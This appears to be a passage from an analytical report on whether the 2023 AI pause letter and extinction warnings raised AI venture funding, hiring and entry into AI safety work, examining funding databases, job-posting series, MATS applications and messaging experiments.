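Microsoft and OpenAI were negotiating their deal before ChatGPT was released. GeekWire reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that emails and testimony show Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was preparing the investment in April 2022. An earlier GeekWire article on the court documents dates the start of negotiations to that summer. According to the same documents, Altman told his staff in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment of as much as $10 billion.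 The talks were "advanced" by 20 October, according to press reports summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported on 10 January that documents sent to investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing. ChatGPT's success may have affected the final terms, but neither warning could have.

Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose the exact size of Microsoft's investment (Capelouto, 2023, *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*), and Fortune expected Microsoft to pay it over several years. The $10 billion that databases record in January 2023 is therefore a reported commitment, only part of which was paid in cash that month.

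Most of the $450 million round that Anthropic announced in May, eight weeks after the letter, may well have been arranged before the letter. Clark's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* reported that Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment in the company. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023) repeated the news on 8 March, six days before GPT-4 and three weeks before the letter. Spark also led the May round. If that was the earlier round with more investors added, only $150 million of it was new, but PitchBook listed the two as separate deals.

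Funding for Inflection, a startup building a personal assistant, gives better support to the view that the letter raised investment. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Inflection in talks to raise up to $675M* (2023) reported the talks on 3 March, before the company had launched a product. On 29 June, Fortune (2023) reported that the finished round came to $1.3 billion. The letter came too late to cause the talks, but it could have led to the additional $625 million. That increase could equally have been an effect of GPT-4 or of Inflection's own assistant, Pi, which came out in May. The investors also included Nvidia, which had just forecast much higher sales. Reid Hoffman, one of Inflection's founders, had dismissed the letter as virtue signalling.

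Amazon's deal with Anthropic came late enough that the talks could have begun after both warnings. The British competition regulator's *Summary of phase 1 decision* shows that Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. A database that records the full $4 billion in September 2023 therefore overstates that year's investment by $2.75 billion.

Valuations had also risen before the letter. In PitchBook's data up to 29 March, the day the press reported the letter, the median generative AI company was worth $90 million before new investment, compared with $42.5 million in 2022 (Fortune, 2023). The 2023 figure covers only nine deals, so the doubling is a rough indication. Stability AI, whose chief executive Emad Mostaque signed the letter, had been seeking funds at a valuation of about $4 billion since at least 4 March (Roof, Bergen and Miller,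 2023, *Stability AI looks to raise funds at $4B valuation*). OpenAI's valuation was about $29 billion in the January reports and at most $29 billion when it closed a share sale in April. That price does not reflect any increase in investors' interest due to GPT-4 or the letter, but the buyers may have agreed on it much earlier.

### One deal in the totals

OpenAI and Anthropic received about 86% of the $12.9 billion that PitchBook had counted by late May, in four deals: Microsoft's $10 billion, OpenAI's $300 million share sale and Anthropic's rounds of $300 million and $450 million. The other companies in the tally raised less than $2 billion combined.

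The same concentration affects Crunchbase's figures for the first half of 2023. AI companies raised $25 billion, down from $29 billion a year earlier, according to Quartz's *Even the ChatGPT-fueled AI boom couldn't offset a slide in venture funding* (2023). *S1 2023 x venture capital* (2023), a summary of Crunchbase's data, notes that the $25 billion includes Microsoft's $10 billion. Crunchbase's total for all startups fell 51% to $144 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2023), which implies about $294 billion in the first half of 2022.

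| First half of | AI, $ billion | All startups, $ billion | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 294 | 10% |
| 2023 | 25 | 144 | 17% |
| 2023 without Microsoft's deal | 15 | 134 | 11% |

Excluding a deal negotiated before either warning, AI funding fell by almost half and AI's share hardly changed. The US figures are similar. Tech Brew (2023) reported in September that AI companies had received 26% of US venture capital so far that year, about $23 billion, compared with an average of 12% in 2018–2022. Subtracting $10 billion from both AI funding and total funding lowers the 26% to about 17%.

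AI Impacts (2023), a research group that studies the future of AI, used Crunchbase to add up AI funding from January 2018 to 28 March 2023, just as the letter came out. In inflation-adjusted dollars, AI companies raised an average of $36 billion a year until August 2020, $87 billion in 2021, and $37 billion a year from July 2022 to March 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than a third of the money in that last period. Funding had therefore more than doubled and fallen back before either warning or the release of GPT-4.

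### A larger share of less money

AI's share of venture capital can rise because AI funding grows or because other funding shrinks, so the rising share that journalists often cited as proof of a boom is not enough to show one. Dowd's figures make it possible to separate the two explanations. They come from Carta, which makes software that startups use to manage their share ownership, and cover *Series A* rounds, usually a startup's first large round after the seed stage.

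In the first quarter of 2023, AI companies on Carta raised $754 million in Series A rounds, 58% more than in the previous quarter. Other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, which was 54% less. Working backwards gives the amounts for the last quarter of 2022:

```
AI:      754 / 1.58   =   477 million
Other:  2100 / 0.46   = 4,565 million
```

AI's share therefore rose from 477/5,042, or 9.5%, to 754/2,854, or 26%. Dowd gives 10% and 27%, and the differences come from rounding. Two other combinations of these figures show the effect each change would have had alone.

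| | Other funding stays level | Other funding falls 54% |
|---|---|---|
| **AI funding stays level** | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| **AI funding rises 58%** | 14% | 26% |

AI's share would have reached only about 14% if other startups had raised as much as before, and it would still have almost doubled if AI funding had not grown. Growth in AI funding accounts for 5 to 8 percentage points of the 17-point rise in AI's share, depending on which change one counts first, and the decline in funding for other startups accounts for the rest.

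Almost none of this funding can be an effect of the warnings, because the letter reached the public three days before the quarter ended. Early-stage deals take an average of 73 days to close, so investors would have begun work on these rounds between about 20 October and 17 January. ChatGPT could have influenced many of them, but even GPT-4 was released after the first meeting for a typical round.

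### Interest rates and money that moved

*Venture capital pulls in its horns in first half of 2023* (Hu, 2023) attributed the general decline partly to sharply higher interest rates. Startups typically promise profits in the distant future, and higher rates make those profits worth less today. A payment of $100 million due in ten years is worth about $91 million today at a 1% rate and $61 million at 5%. Higher rates also let investors earn more from safe bonds. If rates held back AI startups too, investors' enthusiasm for AI could have increased substantially even though AI funding changed little.

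Other startups faced the same interest rates, so their funding can serve as a comparison. In Crunchbase's figures, it fell 55%, from about $265 billion to $119 billion. If AI funding had fallen by the same percentage, it would have been about $13 billion instead of $25 billion. Microsoft's investment accounts for $10 billion of the $12 billion difference, and the other $2 billion covers everything else that favoured AI in those six months, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter. A large positive effect of the letter by the end of June is therefore unlikely, unless something else held AI companies back more than other startups.

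The comparison assumes that AI did not take money from the other companies, which is doubtful. A venture capital fund has a fixed amount to invest, so a partner who becomes excited about AI may turn down a company in another field. Each dollar that moves from another field to AI widens the gap between them by two dollars. One founder told Dowd that investors did not even want to meet startups without generative AI.

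His own company, AptEdge, had sold customer-service software based on machine learning since 2019. It began to rely heavily on generative AI after ChatGPT came out, partly because investors wanted to see it. If enough startups change their descriptions in this way, funding for "generative AI" can grow without any investor choosing a different kind of company.

### What counts as an AI company

PitchBook counted more than $40 billion in funding for AI startups in the first half of 2023, according to Inquirer's *Venture capital funding plunges globally in first half despite AI frenzy* (2023). That is at least 60% more than Crunchbase's $25 billion, although both totals include Microsoft's deal. For all of 2023, SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2023) reports PitchBook's figure for generative AI funding as about $27 billion. Struta (2024) gives $22.7 billion, using data from S&P Global.

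Two totals from Crunchbase lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI startup funding reached a record in 2023. The Decoder's *AI startups reach record funding of nearly $50 billion in 2023* cites Crunchbase, but AI Impacts used the same database and found $87 billion for 2021, which would put 2023 far below the record. The two sources probably define AI companies differently. AI Impacts included every company that Crunchbase labels as artificial intelligence or machine learning, such as the self-driving car company Cruise, which had raised $15 billion. It looked at ten companies chosen at random and got the impression that many used fairly simple technology or did not depend on AI for their main business.

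A single deal can also change whether funding appears to rise or fall. McBride (2023), in *AI hype sends funding for the sector's startups soaring to $17.9 billion*, reported that PitchBook's total for AI companies rose 27% from a year earlier to $17.9 billion in the third quarter of 2023, while funding for all startups fell 31%. That implies a year-earlier AI total of about $14.1 billion. If PitchBook recorded Amazon's full $4 billion for Anthropic in that quarter, leaving the deal out would turn the 27% rise into a fall of about 1%. Counting only the $1.25 billion that Amazon paid in September would give a rise of about 7%.

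Meanwhile, the number of deals fell. PitchBook counted 28% fewer AI deals in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2022 (Sraders, Mathews and Fordyce, 2023, *The Term Sheet monthly wrap*). In the third quarter, the number of generative AI rounds fell by 29% from the previous quarter, although their combined value rose. If alarming talk had made investors in general afraid of missing out, one would expect more rounds, not just larger ones.

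Reporting lags weaken the evidence from deal counts. For all US startups in the second quarter, PitchBook had found 3,011 deals but estimated that the true number was 4,088, or 36% more. If it had missed as large a proportion of AI deals throughout the first half, the fall of 28% would shrink to about 2%. That correction is probably too large, because PitchBook had already had three months to find first-quarter deals that were reported late. A correction of 15%, in line with Hathaway's findings, would leave a fall of about 17%.

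Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied about $18 billion of the $27 billion in generative AI investment that PitchBook counted for 2023. These companies sold computing power to AI startups and employed their own AI researchers, so they depended less than most investors on a public letter to learn that AI might become powerful.

### Spending that venture capital totals omit

Large companies also invest in AI directly by building data centres and paying researchers, and AI Impacts notes that its figures omit this spending. If the warnings made managers fear falling behind, as Brian Merchant argued, part of the effect should appear in their companies' budgets. But a company's *capital spending*, the money spent on buildings and equipment, covers data centres for all its services, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it is for AI. Data centres also take a long time to plan and build, so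 spending in 2023 partly reflects decisions made before ChatGPT.

Adding capital spending to venture funding would count some money twice. SiliconANGLE, citing Semafor, reported that a significant part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. When Microsoft buys servers and OpenAI uses these credits to pay for them, the same computing is counted in both Microsoft's capital spending and OpenAI's funding. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. Some of the investment in OpenAI therefore replaced work Microsoft would otherwise have done itself.

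### How large an effect would stand out

Even if a database recorded every round on the day investors made their decision, the letter's effect would have to be large to stand out, because a few huge rounds make monthly totals so irregular.

AI Impacts found 9,958 rounds worth $263 billion over almost 63 months, which is an average of 158 rounds and $4.2 billion a month. The sizes looked roughly *log-normal*, although AI Impacts did not test this formally. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow the familiar bell curve, so most rounds are small and a few are enormous. If rounds arrive independently, the typical random variation in a monthly total, as a fraction of its average, is

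```
variation = √( exp(s²) / N )
```

where N is the average number of rounds and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. AI Impacts gives no value for s, so the table uses two plausible ones. With an average round of $26 million, an s of 1.5 implies a median round of $8.6 million, and an s of 2 implies $3.6 million. The entries are the smallest changes that would be significant at the 5% level.

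| Comparison | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One month's total with the long-run average | 48%, or $2.0 billion | 115%, or $4.8 billion |
| Nine months' total with the previous nine months | 23%, or $8.5 billion | 54%, or $20 billion |
| Number of rounds in the same two periods | 7% | 7% |
| Median size of a round in the same two periods | 15% | 20% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth, because a round as large as Microsoft's would turn up in almost a third of sets of 9,958 rounds with an s of 2, but in only about one in eighty with an s of 1.5. With an s of 2, AI funding could double in the month after the letter without the increase being statistically significant. An effect would need to be about 1.4 times as large as the table shows to have an 80% chance of being detected. The thresholds for the totals are approximate, since sums of log-normal amounts can be far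 from normally distributed.

Counting rounds or taking their median size gives much more precise results than adding up the dollars invested, because a $10 billion deal then has no more influence than a $10 million one. But PitchBook's counts grew by 11–18% after first publication, which is larger than a 7% change in the number of rounds. To avoid mistaking missing deals for a decline, an analyst would have to wait a year or more before comparing the two periods.

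All these thresholds also assume that only chance and the letter affect funding. Annual funding actually went from $36 billion to $87 billion and back to $37 billion, far more variation than random round sizes would produce. Because GPT-4 and the letter arrived in the same month, monthly totals could at best show their combined effect.

### A guess at ChatGPT's effect

The letter's effect on investment can be compared with that of ChatGPT's release. In an online forum, one participant guessed that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by about $10 billion. He estimated total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and the rest to projects within established companies. Another participant was willing to accept an increase of that size, about 2–5% of the total.

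The reasoning behind the guess was loose. The first participant assumed that AI investment varies by about half from year to year and that products account for half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would then have to account for 8–20% of the products' part, which he found believable. The other pointed out that independent influences combine by adding their variances rather than their sizes. A hundred independent influences of $10 billion each produce a typical variation of √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, so each accounts for 1% of the variance rather than 10%. This made a $10 billion effect easier to believe, since many influences of that size could exist at once.

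The later funding data are consistent with the guess but don't confirm it. AI startups raised $12 billion more in the first half of 2023 than the comparison with other startups predicted, or $2 billion more without Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The whole deal can't be credited to ChatGPT, because the companies were in advanced talks before its launch, but part of it should count if ChatGPT's success made Microsoft willing to commit more. The guess also includes spending inside companies, which the venture data omit.

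The percentage is less certain than the dollar amount because it depends on total investment, which nobody in the discussion knew. The first participant assumed a total of about $100 billion, which would make the same $10 billion an increase of about 11% over what companies would have invested without ChatGPT. A third participant thought the major technology companies would invest only about $50 billion combined. Crunchbase later counted nearly $50 billion for AI startups.

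If ChatGPT's supposed effect of $10 billion is roughly right, the pause letter probably added no more than that, since it would be surprising if a letter led to more investment than a product with 100 million users. This limit is only rough, because a letter can have a larger effect just after a striking new model comes out than it would have had alone. Even $10 billion spread over nine months would be barely statistically significant with the narrower distribution of round sizes, and not significant with the wider one. If the letter had a tenth of ChatGPT's supposed effect, it added $1 billion, less than Inflection raised in a single round and far too little to detect in any of these totals.

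## Job postings and entry into AI work

Companies spend much of the money they raise on staff, so a warning that attracted investment should eventually lead to more hiring. A warning could also influence workers directly. Someone who read the pause letter might apply to an AI company, or decide to work on preventing the dangers, even if no employer had created a new job. Some hiring data record employers' decisions and others record workers' decisions, which helps separate the two effects.

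### What each series counts

Job advertisements measure employers' demand for workers. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, collects them from more than 51,000 websites and counts a posting as an AI job if it mentions at least one skill on its list of AI skills. *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024), from the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that the list has 173 skills, including "Neural Networks" and "ChatGPT". Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) notes that the count leaves out jobs that employers do not advertise online. The job site Indeed searches the advertisements on its own site for AI keywords.

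LinkedIn can also count hires, because members add new employers to their profiles. A hire requires both an employer with a vacancy and a worker who wants it, so a rise in hires could come from more vacancies, more interested workers, or both. Applications are the best measure of workers' interest, although people can apply only where there are openings.

According to LinkedIn's *Future of Work Report* (2023), the share of English-language job postings that mention new AI technologies such as GPT or ChatGPT had risen 21-fold since November 2022, and nine times as many members had AI skills in June 2023 as in January 2016. Fortune (2023) reported LinkedIn's finding that applications had grown 17% faster over two years for postings that mention AI than for others. These periods are all too long to show whether anything changed when the letter came out.

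### How the total fell while generative AI grew

The AI share of US job postings fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which uses Lightcast's data. Generative AI was the only group of AI skills whose share grew. Indeed Hiring Lab (2023, 2024) describes the same contrast.

| US job postings | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
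| Lightcast, all AI | 2.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |
| Lightcast, generative AI | 519 postings (2022) | 10,113 postings (2023, to October) |
| Indeed, all AI | 3.3% (March 2022) | 1.7% (August 2023) |
| Indeed, generative AI | 0.003% (January 2023) | 0.05% (August 2023) |

Generative AI postings could grow while AI postings as a whole declined because generative AI was a small category. In Stanford's figures, its share grew more than tenfold but reached only 0.05% of all postings, so it added less than 0.05 percentage points while the total share of AI postings fell by 0.4 points. The 10,113 postings come from Lightcast's *New Skills Sought for Data Scientists, Machine Learning Engineers, Curriculum Writers* (2023), which counted more than 385,000 AI postings of all kinds in the same period.

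The total fell mainly because technology companies were hiring less. By August 2023, Indeed's postings for software developers were 65% below their early 2022 peak, and postings for mathematics jobs, which include data science, were 56% below theirs. Such a decline can reduce AI's share of all postings even if no employer loses interest in AI. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 postings are for software jobs, and 20% of those mention AI, compared with 1% of the other 940. AI's share is then 2.1%. If software postings halve and nothing else changes, it falls to 1.6%.

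Lightcast's explanation, reported by Stanford HAI, is that large AI employers such as Amazon and Deloitte cut their postings. Amazon also shifted its postings toward delivery drivers and packers and away from software developers. A few employers can move the total because AI hiring is concentrated. In late 2025, 1% of companies accounted for almost 90% of the AI postings on Indeed, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

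Higher interest rates probably contributed, as they did to the fall in venture funding. *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* (Hatton, 2024) mentions the sharp rise in rates as part of an unusual labour market. AI itself probably did not cause the wider slowdown. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no evidence that industries or firms that used more AI had reduced their postings. The fall in the AI share is therefore not good evidence that the warnings scared employers away from AI.

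### Revised figures and new keywords

Lightcast has revised its figures several times, so numbers from different editions can't safely be compared. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the 2023 share as 1.4%, originally 1.6%. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) describes a share of 2.5% in 2025 as 72% higher than in 2022, which implies about 1.5% for 2022, originally 2.0%. Comparing the original 2022 figure with the revised 2023 one gives a fall of 30%, while comparing the revised 2022 figure with the original 2023 one gives a small rise.

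The fall in 2023 seems to be real. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025) calculated the whole series from Lightcast's data in a single calculation and found 1.6% for 2022, 1.3% for 2023 and 1.7% for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the revisions changed the counts but left the year-to-year trends consistent with earlier editions.

New keywords are a more serious problem for counts of generative AI jobs. In April 2023, Lightcast's *What Job Postings Tell Us About AI's Future* left ChatGPT out of its count of AI jobs, but Lightcast's list of skills included it by October 2024. Lightcast added another 24 skills for the 2026 edition of the Stanford report, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A company that had advertised for specialists in "natural language processing" might start asking for experience with "large language models".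 The generative AI count would then rise even if the company hired the same people for the same work.

A posting that mentions generative AI may also have little to do with building it. Business Insider used Lightcast's data to list the companies with the most such postings between September 2022 and September 2023. The education company Chegg had 377, more than Meta's 330. Chegg's openings included contract work using AI tools to write lesson plans. eWeek's *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds* reports that some advertisements mention AI only because the employer uses it in recruitment.

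### Months between a decision and a job

An employer who reacted to the pause letter by hiring would have had to budget for the position, get it approved and write the advertisement before posting a job. There seems to be no good estimate of how long this took AI companies in 2023, and without one a researcher could easily match a change in postings to almost any event.

Indeed's broad AI share fell to a low of 1.64% in June 2023, then rose to 2% by the end of February 2024. The low came about three months after both GPT-4 and the letter, and six or seven months after ChatGPT, so any of the three could have caused the rise if its effect was delayed. A recovery in technology hiring is a less likely explanation, because software postings fell by another 11% over those months while the share of them that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 22%. The number of AI-related software postings therefore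 grew by only about 3% (0.89 × 22/19 ≈ 1.03).

Growth in generative AI job postings did not clearly accelerate after the letter. Indeed reported a fivefold rise in the four months to the end of August 2023, which implies a share of about 0.01% at the end of April and subsequent growth of about 50% a month. Between January and the end of April, the share grew from 0.003% to 0.01%, or by 35–50% a month. If employers took at least a month to react, most of the letter's effect would fall in the later period, when growth was at most somewhat faster. But the published figures are heavily rounded, and the earlier rate could have been anywhere from 27% to 64%. *The Generative AI Job Market* (Hatton, Magrini and Milde, 2025) dates the acceleration in these postings to early 2023 and connects it with tools like ChatGPT.

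LinkedIn's hiring series reacts even more slowly because of how LinkedIn calculates it. Each month, LinkedIn divides the hiring rate for AI workers by the hiring rate for all workers, compares this ratio with its value a year earlier, and averages the last twelve of these comparisons. If the letter had permanently raised AI hiring by 12% from April 2023, the series would show 1% in April and 9% in December, reach 12% in March 2024, and then fall back to zero over the following year. A sudden, permanent increase would therefore look like a slow rise and fall. The actual US figures were about 6% for 2023 and 25% for 2024, but they also include the effects of everything else that influenced AI hiring in those years.

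### Comparing three kinds of work

The most informative comparison would be among jobs training frontier models (the most capable ones), jobs in AI safety, and jobs in ordinary machine learning, such as fraud detection. It would need data on postings and applications for each group before and after GPT-4, the letter and the extinction statement. The table shows what one might expect around the time of the letter.

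| Kind of work | Only GPT-4 had an effect | The letter also advertised AI | The letter also drew people into safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Rises from mid-March | Rises further after 29 March | No further rise |
| AI safety | Rises somewhat | Little further change | Applications rise further |
| Ordinary machine learning | Little change | May rise, if managers fear falling behind | No further rise |

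Postings for ordinary machine learning jobs would be the comparison, since they were affected by the same layoffs and interest rates. Dividing the change in frontier postings by the change in ordinary ones, as with the negative-control searches, would remove much of the effect of the technology slump, but not the effect of GPT-4, which gave companies a reason to want people who could build something similar.

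Applications to jobs that were already open would be more useful than postings for measuring the letter's effect. A person can apply on the day they read a letter, so a jump in applications on 29 March would be much easier to distinguish from the continuing response to GPT-4 than a change in postings some months later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind presumably have daily application records, but there appear to be no published figures.

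The public categories of job postings are too broad to isolate jobs building AI models or jobs reducing catastrophic risk. Lightcast's generative AI group combines people who build models with people who use them. The closest group to safety in the Stanford reports is "AI ethics, governance, and regulations", which includes much work unrelated to catastrophic risk and made up only 0.02% of US postings in 2024. Counting advertisements from the few companies that train frontier models would be more specific, but the numbers would be small. If these companies normally posted 100 such jobs a quarter and the count varied only by chance, it would have to change by about 28 from one quarter to the next to be significant at the 5% level. A single advertisement can also cover several hires.

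### Applications to AI safety programmes

Data on people entering AI safety are better, partly because training programmes report on their applicants. One of the largest programmes is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that the programme accepted 69 of 461 applicants that summer. The summer 2022 programme had 31 fellows and accepted about a third of applicants, which suggests that 90–100 people applied. Applications therefore grew roughly fivefold in a year.

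The timing makes it impossible to say how much of this growth the letter caused. MATS opened applications on 8 April 2023, ten days after the letter reached the press, and closed them on 7 May. All 461 people applied after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter, and before the extinction statement. Even daily counts would be hard to interpret, because people often apply just before a deadline and Hinton's departure from Google made news in the last week of applications.

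The programme's recruitment had also changed. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, so few people would have known about it. For summer 2023, it advertised more widely, on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It had not seen a massive influx from these sources when it described the change, but applications were still open. Applications have also kept growing without a new pause letter each year. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), nearly five times as many as in 2023.

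The number of participants is a worse measure of interest than the number of applicants. MATS lacked the money and mentors to accept every good candidate in 2023. Its main research phase had 60 participants that summer. The following winter programme had 63, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Interest could have doubled between the two programmes without changing these numbers much. The winter programme also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which might have discouraged some applicants.

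Introductory courses have looser entry requirements, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs them, held application rounds before and after the warnings. One closed on 5 January 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications Open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, and another on 25 June. Comparing applicant numbers for the two rounds could show the combined effect of GPT-4 and both warnings, though BlueDot renamed the course from "AGI" to "AI" Safety Fundamentals around the second round, which may have widened its appeal. Those numbers do not seem to be public. BlueDot reports more than 2,000 graduates since 2022, but that total doesn't show when they became interested.

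It would help to know why people applied to MATS. Its interest form for summer 2023, which received 381 responses, included a related question, "How did you hear about us?" MATS concluded that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to help others. This makes it less likely that most applicants had first heard of the risks through the letter. But the answers show how applicants found the programme, not why they applied. Someone who became worried because of the letter and later found MATS on a forum would probably name the forum.

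### What later careers would add

If surveys showed that the letter had brought hundreds of people into AI safety, that would be evidence that a warning can recruit people. It would not be evidence that the letter sped up AI development, since many of the recruits would be trying to make AI safer. Some might later help build more capable models, but others might have done that work if they had never become worried.

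Any effect on AI development depends on how many of the people the letter drew into safety later trained frontier models, compared with how many of them would have done so without it. If the letter drew in 100 people and 10 later trained frontier models, but 15 of the same 100 would have done so without the letter, the industry ended up with 5 fewer workers.

When MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars what they would have done if they had not joined the program, 41% said they might have worked at a technology company, and one scholar expected to have supported research on making AI more capable. They could choose several answers, and half also selected independent research. MATS believes that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway.

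MATS reports that three alumni of its early programmes described themselves as working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and one of those two also did safety work. In a fundraising post for MATS, Ryan Kidd says that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. These numbers suggest that relatively few alumni moved to building more capable models, but only 46% of those from the first four programmes answered the survey described in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024). People who had left safety work may have been less likely to reply.

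The 392 applicants whom MATS turned down in summer 2023 could matter more than its alumni. They were interested in AI, and many presumably had technical skills. Following their careers would show whether people who become worried about AI but can't find work in safety tend to leave the field or take jobs at the companies building it.

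## Experiments and the testimony of those involved

Career records could show where people who worry about AI end up working, but not whether a warning led them there. An experiment can isolate a warning's effect because researchers choose at random which participants read it. Those who read it and those who don't answer in the same week, can use the same models and have seen the same news about GPT-4, so on average the two groups differ only in whether they read the warning. The difference between their average answers therefore estimates its effect, even though GPT-4 and the pause letter came out only two weeks apart.

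*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March that year, before and after the event. Little other AI news can have reached the audience during the talk, so the design avoids most of the confounding that affects evidence from 2023. But the study had no control group. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have changed their answers because they could guess what the organisers hoped to hear. A second audience, randomly assigned to a talk on another subject, would have shown how much answers change for reasons like that.

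### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's current harms. The search-data analysis of December 2023 could examine this claim only by assuming what caused what. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three experiments, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

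One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not explain the results. This table compares the group that read about existential threats with the control group.

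| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophes | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
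| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four significant results even if the headlines had no effect. After adjustment, the headlines clearly raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. Only the 0.42-point drop in Study 2 suggests distraction. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, and that study's estimate and P value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a drop of that size.

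The second group of rows in the table bears on the dispute about advertising. In Study 1, headlines about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing everyday harms. This would be expected if readers mainly took away that AI is powerful, as Holden Karnofsky feared they might. But the evidence was weaker in Study 3. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so fear could raise a reader's ratings even if the reader was no more impressed by the technology.

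Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but not willingness to invest in AI, work on it or use it. The closest outcomes, both added in Study 2, were how powerful people thought AI was and how they felt about it. They have published their data, so someone could check whether the headlines about extinction made AI seem more powerful and, if so, whether people also liked it more.

The control group also doesn't represent a 2023 without the warnings. By 2024, participants in every group had had a year to hear about the pause letter and the extinction statement. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of five more headlines on people who may already have known the argument. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

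Effects on readers may also differ from effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but considers the effects on funding and institutional agendas an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for funding than risk talk, arguing that ChatGPT drew interest and investment, which then led to more concern about risk. That is a good reason not to credit the warnings with the whole boom, but they may still have had a smaller effect on top of ChatGPT's.

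### Ranking messages and polling the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI risk would make people take civic action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

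Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18–24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes. The researchers suggest that people push away reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. If so, warning of extinction would also be a poor way to advertise AI, at least to the general public.

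This method measures only relative appeal. Everyone had to pick a winner and a loser from each set of four, so the existential messages would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly, and the jobs messages could have come first without persuading anyone to sign anything. The results also don't show whether a message that recruits campaigners would attract customers or investors. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, and the result supports the campaign strategy they recommend.

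Polls from 2023 show how the public received the two warnings. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an April survey of 2,444 American adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It estimated that 51% of the population supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. The polling company YouGov had found 58–61% support. One version of YouGov's question mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, whereas Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed.

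Wording can also create a false trend. In January 2023, 9% of Americans told Monmouth University's pollsters that AI would do more good than harm. In the April poll, the figure was 48%. But Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and the April poll offered more possible answers. Comparing the two figures could therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-4 and the letter had made Americans much more optimistic.

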